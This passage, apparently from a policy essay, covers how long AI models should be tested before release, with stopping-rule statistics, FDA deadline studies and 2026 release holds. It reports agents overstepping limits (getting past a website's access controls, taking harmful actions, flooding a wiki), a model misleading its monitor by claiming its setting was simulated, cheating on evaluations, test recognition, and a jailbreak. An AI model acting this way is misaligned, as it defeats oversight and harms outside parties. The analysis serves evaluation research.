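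These events happened during testing or training but were discovered later, so a longer testing period would have helped only if someone had used it to check the records. Anthropic began checking because of another company's disclosure, which did not depend on Anthropic's testing schedule. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have waited another month before release and still not found them.

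METR's catalogue suggests that checking would often be enough. In none of its 44 incidents did an agent take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This may not last. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. OpenAI has a related difficulty. Fortune (2026) reports that the company found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

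A different test might have exposed the tendencies behind the incidents before any real organisation was harmed. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area. After the incidents it built one, in a fully simulated setting. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, so two runs would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem. Opus 4.6 did so in 21% of runs, so ten runs would have had a 91% chance of revealing it.

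Those figures make the new test look somewhat better than it is. Anthropic designed it with hindsight, and the automated auditor that runs it tries to bring out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Still, the gap is large enough that a few days with this test would have been more useful than months with the old ones.

Grading can also go wrong during a test. In another of the June incidents that Forlini describes, an internal OpenAI model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI model that graded the task did not consistently flag this, and marked some of the resulting answers correct. Longer testing with the same grader would have repeated the mistake.

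Extra time was more useful once investigators knew where to look. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It changed its mind by September, after rerunning parts of the records with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. The company regrets relying so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and says its wish to disclose quickly limited the first analysis. METR's independent investigation has an initial term of eight weeks, which METR and Anthropic can extend.

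The clearest support for longer testing comes from real use inside companies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Similarly, the most worrying behaviours of Anthropic's Mythos Preview emerged in internal use after the 24-hour review. In both cases, the extra time helped because people were giving the model real work.

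### Known inside, unknown outside

Some problems are known to others before the public learns of them. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

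The activity went back to mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had learned of it weeks earlier and kept quiet while it dealt with the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI explained that the incident resembled others it had already shared.

OpenAI already knew about this case, so a duty to publish would have made it public sooner, but longer testing would not have. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the US so far wouldn't cover such events, and that voluntary disclosure has limits.

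OpenAI became more open afterwards. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, together with six reports of incidents from the previous six months. A month later the public total was 19. Most of the 19 date from May or June, so the increase mainly reflects more searching and publishing, not a sudden rise in misbehaviour.

### Which problems become public

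Public cases exaggerate how much testing misses, because users tend to post about the problems they find, while developers can fix the problems that testers catch before release and never mention them.

Suppose testers catch 90 problems in a model and users later find another 10. If the developer mentions only 10 of the 90, while all 10 of the users' discoveries become public, people relying on the public record will conclude that testing missed half of the problems, when it actually missed a tenth. GPT-3 is a small example of this uneven disclosure. The user's tweet about JavaScript was public from the start, but outsiders know that OpenAI had already discovered the model's Italian and Python because Amodei mentioned it on stage.

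Other omissions bias the record in the opposite direction. A company may keep a late discovery to itself, as OpenAI did with the wiki, and some problems have not been found yet. The newest models are affected most, because people have had the least time to find their faults. Nobody knows how large any of these biases is, so the overall error could go in either direction.

Differences in how much companies publish also distort comparisons between them. Anthropic's system cards account for 21 of the incidents in METR's catalogue, 13 of them involving Mythos Preview, while OpenAI's blog post accounts for three. This gap may reflect how much each company wrote down more than how often its agents misbehaved. A regulator who used such totals to decide which developers need longer testing windows could penalise the ones that report the most.

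## When to stop testing: the statistics and the costs

If a model passes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 3,300 uses. At 100 million uses a day, a failure rate just under that limit would still mean about 30,000 failures a day. More trials without a failure would lower the limit but never bring it to zero. Testers therefore have to decide when to stop by estimating what failures they have yet to find and what further testing would cost.

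### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of its uses. The chance that *n* independent trials all pass is 1 − *p* raised to the power *n*. The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which such a lucky run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use the 3/*n* rule for series of more than 30 patients.

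Testers would need 300 million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day at 100 million uses a day. At 100 trials a second, that takes about five weeks, and a person or an automated grader has to judge every answer.

The bound describes a bad case, so it is a poor estimate for calculating costs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later decision calculations. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, the expected failure rate after 10,000 clean trials is about one in 10,000. At that rate there would be 10,000 failures a day, a third of what the bound allows. Testers with good evidence that the failure is rarer can use a lower figure.

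Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a clean test shows about future running time. Suppose a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and the tester started with no opinion about its reliability. The chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another thousand. A model used 100 million times a day reaches 10,000 uses in under nine seconds. If it completed 10,000 test trials without failing, there is a 50% chance that its first failure will come within nine seconds of launch.

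Littlewood and Strigini were considering systems such as aircraft controls, which were required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failure, a system would first have to run for a billion hours without failure in testing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. A tester who already has good reason to trust the software needs less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from that earlier belief. A good track record helps only modestly. If a company's last five models were all acceptable and testers know nothing else, the sixth has a 6 in 7 chance of being acceptable, according to the paper's formula.

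Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in their follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test setup is sound and whether the program that judges the results can be trusted. AI evaluators have this difficulty too. If an automated grader misses half of all failures, 10,000 clean results provide only as much evidence as 5,000 from a grader that misses none, and the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

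### What rare findings reveal about missing ones

The 3/*n* bound uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. Testers can learn more by also counting the different things they saw, including harmless ones.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If a survey has turned up many species exactly once, there are probably others just as rare that it missed by chance. The Good–Turing estimate makes this precise. If *f*₁ kinds of finding have each appeared exactly once in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is about

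$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images, with a fuzzer that recorded which path each input took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found about 4,900 paths and no crashes. It had seen 447 of the paths only once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. Böhme counts a first crash as a new path, so the chance that the next input would cause a crash was no higher than that.

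After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would find a new path had fallen to about 8 in 10 million, and the expected wait for a new path had risen from a minute and a half to 15 minutes. The fuzzer had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach, up from 78% at 12 hours. Six more days raised that estimate to 99.7%.

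A tester who looked only at the time since the last discovery would have been badly misled. That gap was 18 minutes after 12 hours of testing and 31 seconds after 24 hours, although discoveries had become about ten times rarer. Similarly, having found nothing new since Tuesday is weak evidence when deciding whether to launch a model.

To use the method on a model, testers could sort the misbehaviour in 10,000 conversations into kinds. If 12 kinds appeared exactly once, the chance that the next conversation shows a new kind would be about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. At 100 million conversations a day, about 120,000 would show a kind of misbehaviour the testers had never seen. These numbers are invented, and the estimate depends on how finely the testers divide up misbehaviour, so they should choose their categories before they count.

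The estimate can also be too high or too low. It assumes that the search stays the same, but many fuzzers build on what they have found, so their chance of reaching a particular error rises during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who relied on those estimates might stop when the search needed to be orders of magnitude longer. Human specialists who attack a model also learn from their failures, so the estimate is probably too low for them.

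The estimate can be too high when one trial reveals many new things at once. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the hundredth run of a program enters a rarely visited region, and the number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimated probability then rises above 10, though a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, which gives an estimate of 3 in 100. On real programs, a tester following the older estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping. For AI agents, this suggests that a long session with a dozen new kinds of misbehaviour should count only once.

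### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still answer it on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted failures that a small test would not show. For each prompt, they measured how likely the model was to produce the bad behaviour, even when that chance was tiny. They then tracked how the highest of these probabilities rose as they tried more prompts.

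The rise follows a fairly regular pattern. If we write the worst prompt's success probability as 10 to the power −*x*, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies *x* by roughly the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts works once in a million tries (*x* = 6) and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (*x* = 4), so the factor is two thirds. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then work about once in 460 tries (*x* = 2.7), and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60 (*x* = 1.8). A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

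Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, using a result from the statistics of extreme values. They tried it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

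Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but isn't what a misuser cares about. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that suggested the answer was harmful. Their predictions of when the worst prompt would work more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points in the highest probability.

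A model that answers enough prompts will give some harmful answers, even if each prompt has only a tiny chance of producing one and no single prompt is worth an attacker's time.

The method could save a lot of calendar time, since computers can sample a few thousand prompts repeatedly in hours. But Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million real ones is a hundred-thousandfold increase. They also assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, whereas attackers change their approach after each refusal.

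### Comparing a flaw with a day

None of these estimates gives a date. To get one, testers can compare what another day of testing saves with what it costs.

A common starting point is the Goel–Okumoto model. *Modeling Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time* traces it to a 1979 paper that treated failures as random events whose average rate changes over time. The model assumes a limited supply of flaws. If there are *a* flaws in total and testers find a share *b* of the remaining ones each day, the number they have found by day *t* is on average

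$$a\,(1 - e^{-bt})$$

The daily rate of discovery is the slope of this curve, *abe*^(−*bt*). It is highest on the first day and falls steadily. Let *c* be the extra cost of finding a flaw after release instead of before, and let *f* be the cost of a day's delay. Another day of testing is worth it as long as the flaws it would reveal save more than *f*. Testing should stop when the two are equal:

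$$c\,a\,b\,e^{-bt} = f \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{1}{b}\,\ln\frac{abc}{f}$$

In an invented example, a model has 20 flaws, *b* is 0.1, each flaw found late costs $5 million, and each day of delay costs $1 million. Testing should then stop on day 23, with two flaws left. The table compares day 23 with other stopping dates.

| Stop on day | Flaws left | Cost of delay | Cost of late flaws | Total |
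|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | $7 million | $50 million | $57 million |
| 16 | 4 | $16 million | $20 million | $36 million |
| 23 | 2 | $23 million | $10 million | $33 million |
| 30 | 1 | $30 million | $5 million | $35 million |
| 60 | Almost none | $60 million | Under $1 million | $60 million |

Stopping after a week is expensive, and so is testing until almost no problems are left to find. The total cost hardly changes if testing stops anywhere between about day 17 and day 30, so a fixed testing period of roughly the right length would cost little more than the ideal one.

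If flaws are harder to find and *b* is only 0.05, testing should stop on day 32, with four flaws left. If a developer wrongly assumed *b* was 0.1 and stopped on day 23, the mistake would cost only about $2.5 million.

Flaws that are harder to find don't always justify longer testing, though. At *b* = 0.01, the first day of testing saves only as much as it costs, so the optimal testing time under the formula is zero, with all 20 flaws unfound. This means that such testing isn't worth its cost, not that the model is safe to release. The formula only compares release dates and leaves out the options of never releasing the model or waiting for a better test.

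The developer could calculate the date before testing begins, because it depends only on the four inputs. But nobody knows in advance how many flaws a new model has. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule by Dalal and Mallows (1988) that uses the number of flaws found so far, *k*. In the notation used here, testing stops as soon as

$$\frac{f}{c}\cdot\frac{e^{bt}-1}{b} \ge k$$

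With the invented costs, the left side reaches 18 on day 23. If the model had 20 flaws, testers would have found 18 by then and would stop. If it had 40, they would have found 36 by then and would continue until day 30. If it had only 10, they would stop on day 16. In each case, about two flaws would remain. This open-ended rule takes costs into account and lets everybody see what would end the testing, without setting a date.

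An optimal stopping point can still leave many bugs. The note applies the rule to simulated data with 1,250 bugs, where a day of testing costs five times as much as a bug found late. Testing stops on day 82, with 989 bugs found and about 261 left.

### If the flaws never run out

The Goel–Okumoto model assumes that testers will eventually find everything. The Musa–Okumoto model assumes that discoveries slow down but never end. If the rate starts at *λ* a day and *θ* controls how fast it decays, the number found by day *t* is

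$$\frac{1}{\theta}\,\ln(1 + \lambda\theta t)$$

and the daily rate is *λ*/(1 + *λθt*). With the same starting rate as before, two flaws a day, and a decay parameter of 0.1, the rate is 2/(1 + 0.2*t*). At $5 million a flaw and $1 million a day, testing should stop when the rate reaches 0.2 a day. That happens on day 45, almost twice as late as in the first model.

| Flaws found by | Goel–Okumoto | Musa–Okumoto |
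|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Day 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Day 28 | 19 | 19 |
| Day 45 | 20 | 23 |
| Day 365 | 20 | 43 |

Both models predict 19 discoveries in the first four weeks. The actual count would typically vary by about four in either direction, so an evaluator could hardly tell from a month of results which model was right. But one model implies that about one flaw remains, while the other predicts 24 more discoveries over the next 11 months.

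The testing record of a military-style command and control system, which Littlewood and Strigini published in 1993, looks more like the Musa–Okumoto model. The system's estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130, but testing had to run nearly 12 times as long. Under Goel–Okumoto, the time between failures should grow faster and faster. Here it grew roughly in a straight line, as it should under Musa–Okumoto, and if anything the growth slowed towards the end. This is only one program, though Littlewood and Strigini had consistently seen similar diminishing returns in their own work.

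Their explanation is that frequent faults show up early and get fixed, which leaves the rare ones. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Each of these faults is almost harmless alone, but a product with millions of users can accumulate 5,000 years of running in a day.

Jailbreaks probably fit the second model too, since UK AISI kept finding new ones after every round of repairs to GPT-5.6. A limited supply is more plausible for a narrow, well-defined defect, such as a wrongly configured filter. A developer could use both models and treat the gap between day 23 and day 45 as a measure of its uncertainty.

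### Looking at the results early

Under all these rules, testers check their results while the test is still running. This is safe if the rule accounts for the repeated checks, but misleading if testers stop when they like the results.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of trials, and a developer wants to report a rate of 5% or less. If the developer runs 40 trials and passes the model when it misbehaves in at most two, the model has a 22% chance of passing. If the developer also checks the results after 20 trials, and stops and passes the model when it has misbehaved in at most one, the chance of passing rises to 43%, although the model is the same. The reported rate will also be too low on average, because the developer stops early only when the first trials happened to go well.

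Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, credits Abraham Wald with pioneering a better approach, sequential analysis, in quality control. Wald's test compares two possibilities that the testers define in advance. For example, they might call a failure rate of one in 10,000 acceptable and one in 1,000 unacceptable. After each trial, they update the ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{\text{probability of the results if the model is unacceptable}}{\text{probability of the results if the model is acceptable}}$$

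To keep the chances of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting a model at about 5% each, testers stop and reject it if the likelihood ratio Λ reaches 19, accept it if Λ falls to 1/19, and otherwise continue testing.

Each clean trial lowers Λ by about 0.09%, and each failure multiplies it by ten. A model with no failures passes after about 3,270 trials. One failure adds about 2,560 clean trials to that requirement. A model that fails twice within the first 1,840 trials is rejected at once. The test has no fixed length, but the testers can't keep going until a lucky run passes the model, because the same rule also sets when the model is rejected.

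Early stopping does less harm when the question is whether a model can do something at all, since one success shows that it can. Early stopping mainly biases estimates of rates and comparisons, which people often use to argue that a model is safe enough.

UK AISI has built sequential stopping into a free tool called optstop. During an evaluation, the tool keeps calculating a range that probably contains the model's true score. It stops collecting data once that range is narrow enough, whether the score is good or bad. With a threshold of 0.05, the range can extend about 2.5 percentage points either side of the estimate, and by default it has a 97% probability of containing the true score. The tool can stop repeating one task while it continues with others. It also stops if the range has stopped narrowing much and more data would barely help.

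Pilditch tested optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level. Each had about 200 tasks with ten repetitions, or roughly 2,000 trials. Every trial was run while optstop recorded when it would have stopped, so the shortened result could be compared with the full one. The tool would have skipped 81% of the trials on average, with a range of 57% to 97%. Stopping early would have changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points and never by more than 2.2.

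The savings were largest for scores on a continuous scale, where each answer carries more information than a pass or fail. They ranged from 59% to 84% on pass-or-fail tasks. With the same savings, the seven-day hacking evaluation imagined earlier, which also had 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, could finish in one to three days. It might take somewhat longer, because the tool can cancel later attempts only once it has results from earlier ones.

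These results come from one test design on public benchmarks, none of which involved long agent tasks. For three of the nine combinations, the data alone were not enough to show that stopping early made no practical difference, though the pooled results were. In a separate simulation of pass-or-fail scoring, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests that evaluators check the savings on their own data by running the tool on completed evaluations, then alongside live ones, before letting it stop any.

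Rare successes need to be measured more carefully, because a single one can matter more than the average. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the threshold. At the threshold Pilditch used, the range must then be narrower than one percentage point. That is reasonable for a capability test with a few hundred tasks. But testers looking for very rare failures would need a far stricter threshold, because a range from zero to almost 1% would still allow nearly a million failures a day with 100 million daily uses.

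The tool can free up computing power for other tests, which is valuable when the testing window is short. Evaluators can't use it to check whether they have chosen the right tasks or elicited the model's best performance.

### When the assumptions fail

The 3/*n* bound assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose testers run 500 prompts 20 times each and see no failures. If failures depend mostly on the prompt, the 10,000 trials count as only about 500, and the bound is 0.6% instead of 0.03%. Jones and colleagues found that risk is often concentrated in a few prompts, so adding new prompts is usually better than repeating old ones. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that reliability in one setting doesn't carry over to another.

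The discovery models assume that fixing a flaw removes it and adds no new ones, but *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* points out that fixes often create more bugs. Retraining a model can change much more than patching ordinary software does. After a large change, the old trials provide little evidence about the new version, so testers have to restart some of the count.

A model that recognises tests is a worse problem, because it can make a large sample almost useless. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 99% of trials. Then only about 100 of 10,000 clean trials reveal anything about its behaviour in real use, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. If it recognised every test, running more trials would provide no further information about that behaviour.

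The suspicion can be justified. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite the institute's countermeasures. In July the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. As with METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, running the same tasks more often would not solve this.

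The cost estimates may be the weakest part of the calculation. In the invented example, a wrong guess about *b* cost about $2.5 million. If a late flaw actually costs $50 million, not the assumed $5 million, testing should continue until day 46, and stopping on day 23 would cost about $67 million more than necessary.

The best date also depends on who bears the costs. Suppose the developer bears only $1 million of the $5 million that each late flaw costs, and users and other people bear the rest. The developer's best date is then day 7, with ten flaws left, while the best date for everyone together is still day 23. A one-week test can therefore be rational for a company and bad for the public, even if both agree on every fact about the model. Delay also has costs for other people, which could make the public's best date earlier.

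The calculation is unreliable when one of the flaws could be catastrophic. If the original example also included a 1% chance of a flaw that would cause $1 trillion in damage, and testers could find it as easily as the others, the stopping date would move from day 23 to day 69. With a 0.1% chance, it would move to day 47. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten. The flaw might also be much harder to find than ordinary ones, which would make more testing of the same kind nearly useless against it. A developer concerned about such a flaw would do better to decide in advance what evidence or protection it needs before release, and to use the cost formula only for flaws it could afford to fix later.

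## How deadlines and open delays change decisions

A deadline can make reviewers hurry, while a review without one can drag on or give someone a way to block a product. The cost calculation leaves out these effects because it assumes that people test equally well with or without a deadline. The best measurements of hurrying come from US drug approval, but the evidence on open delays consists only of individual cases. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were each kept from the public for a period with no set end date.

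### Drug reviewers and the calendar

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return tries to finish its reviews by target dates. Congress shortened the standard review to 10 months in 1997 and kept 6 months for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* says the agency promised to decide on 90% of new drugs by these dates, though no law required it to. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the drop wasn't due to the target dates alone.

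A drug doesn't go on sale just because the FDA misses its deadline for a decision, and reviewers who still have doubts at the deadline can reject the drug or ask for more evidence. But the deadline may lead them to decide sooner than they otherwise would.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, all at Harvard, looked for signs of this in a 2008 paper. According to Harvard Magazine, they compared the timing of FDA approvals before and after deadlines were introduced, using every new molecular entity (a drug whose active ingredient is new to the market) that the agency reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Once there were deadlines, approvals began to bunch in the weeks before them. Drugs approved in those weeks were also more likely to have safety problems later than drugs that got more time and scrutiny.

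The paper put the odds of a later safety withdrawal for drugs approved just before a deadline at 5.5 times those of other drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The interval is wide because withdrawals are rare. FDA staff then disputed the data in the same journal, and Carpenter and his co-authors replied with corrected estimates, so the 5.5 figure is not reliable. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals and safety warnings.

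*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by a separate team including Downing and Ross, is a better guide to the size of the difference. The team studied 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017. Healio (2017) reports three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the strongest kind on a US drug label) and 59 safety communications over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. These 123 events affected 32% of the drugs.

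The table shows how often such events occurred in certain groups of drugs compared with the rest, after adjusting for other characteristics. HealthDay reports the same ratios for the four groups with higher rates.

| Group | Rate of safety events relative to other drugs |
|---|---|
| Psychiatric drugs | 3.78 |
| Accelerated approval, on early signs of benefit | 2.20 |
| Biologics, made from living organisms | 1.93 |
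| Approval close to the deadline | 1.90 (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05) |
| Review under 200 days | 0.46 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.87) |

About 24% of the drugs were approved close to the deadline. If hurrying caused the whole difference between these drugs and the others, it would account for roughly 22 of the 123 events. Given the interval around the ratio, the number could be anywhere from 5 to 40. Even at 40, hurrying would not explain most of the late safety problems.

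The drugs reviewed fastest had the fewest problems afterwards, which counts against the view that a short review is dangerous in itself. A likely explanation is that reviewers finish early with the straightforward drugs and are still arguing about the doubtful ones when the deadline comes. The doubtful drugs would have more problems later under any timetable. Adjusting for the type of drug doesn't rule out this explanation, because reviewers can have very different doubts about two psychiatric drugs.

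In Carpenter's comparison, though, the drugs that ran past the deadline did better than those approved just before it. If doubtful drugs were the whole explanation, the later drugs should have looked at least as bad. Hurrying therefore probably does some harm, but neither study can cleanly separate that harm from the effect of difficult cases.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Half of the drugs that had safety events had their first one more than 4.2 years after approval. According to The Hospitalist, rare and slow harms appear only in wider use because most of the trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. An extra month of FDA review would have given reviewers more time to consider those trials but no data from new patients.

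AI evaluators spend much of their testing window producing the evidence, so a deadline leaves them less time to run experiments as well as less time to think. For this reason, the drug studies may understate the harm of a short window.

A short testing period is less harmful when the developer can reverse a release. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o within about a day of deciding to, whereas a patient can't undo a drug's side effects. Late discovery of many faults is therefore less harmful in AI models than in drugs, but restoring an earlier version doesn't help if an attacker has already used the model or somebody has copied its weights.

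Deadlines also put pressure on different people in AI testing than in drug review. An FDA reviewer who hurries may approve a drug too soon, but an outside AI evaluator usually doesn't decide whether a model is released. When Apollo Research ran short of time with Claude Opus 4.6, it declined to give an assessment, and Anthropic released the model. The people tempted to settle doubts quickly are the company's own decision-makers, and no comparable data exist about them.

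Finally, an AI company can start using an unreleased model right away, whereas a drug company earns nothing from a pill while the FDA reviews it. Holding the model back from the public doesn't stop this use unless the hold explicitly covers it, which is the main reason some people who worry about AI oppose long holds.

### Three models kept from the public in 2026

Different parties imposed the holds on the three models, and the holds had very different effects on people inside the companies. Mythos 5 has its own row because its partners regained access earlier than Fable 5's users.

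| Model | Who decided | Dates | Length | Who still had access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | From 24 February, no public release by late June | Over 4 months | Staff, and some partners from 7 April |
| Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | 12–30 June | 18 days | Some Anthropic staff |
| Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | 12–26 June for some US organisations, longer for others | 14 days or more | Some Anthropic staff |
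| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 26 June–9 July | 13 days | OpenAI, and about 20 companies at first |

Anthropic never found that Mythos Preview was safe for everyone. The company released a newer model to the public as Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, on 9 June, 105 days after staff got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on the problem. Anthropic also set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless.

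Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and planned to narrow it later. It estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Launching early gave other users access sooner, but the filter blocked harmless questions from biologists. A developer with a deadline can do the same whenever it knows how to block more than necessary. This makes the deadline easier to meet but doesn't make the tests more complete.

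### Export controls on Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls for such a purpose. Anthropic complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

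The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining the report with the government and Amazon, and found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

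Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but others can easily check it because most of the models were publicly available. If it is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing. A few days of comparison with existing models would probably have shown this, and the government could have asked for that comparison before it acted.

The hold produced a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. According to Anthropic, staff at CAISI tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because the staff judged the old safeguards strong too, the new filter seems less likely to be the reason the hold ended.

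The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research and computing for government tests. Most of these commitments will help with later releases, but they could hardly have made Fable 5 safer on 1 July, when users got it back.

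A hold with no stated condition for ending it gives the reviewer a lot of bargaining power. The company loses money every day and doesn't know what would satisfy the reviewer, so it has reason to offer whatever it can. The public may like the result, but the length of the hold then depends on the negotiation as well as the tests, and a company with less to offer might wait much longer to deploy the same model.

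### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI began discussing its next model with the administration before the Fable 5 dispute. In the week of the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports.

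According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* was more sceptical, because the request came just two weeks after the order against Anthropic and the voluntary framework that the White House had promised did not yet exist. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making the arrangement the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

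Quartz (2026) reports that the preview ended on 9 July, when the administration approved a broad release. OpenAI had planned to use the time to learn whether its safeguards let legitimate users finish their work, and to keep attacking those safeguards with outside specialists. Its private red teams would have had about three weeks of testing before a full public launch on 26 June, and the preview extended that to five.

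Even with the extra days, OpenAI did not catch everything. The incident with the stranger's cryptocurrency wallet happened on the day the preview began, but OpenAI didn't notice it until September.

Neither of the government's holds lasted long. A 30-day limit, like the one in the White House's scheme for early access, would not have shortened the restriction on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. But both cases involved large companies, angry customers and constant press coverage, so they are weak evidence about how long a review with no deadline would last for a little-known developer.

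### The argument for releasing sooner

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, warned companies against delaying public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It made this argument in *Beware delaying public deployment*, published in AI Futures Notes in the summer of 2026. The group fears that an AI system with its own goals, or a few people controlling one, could take over.

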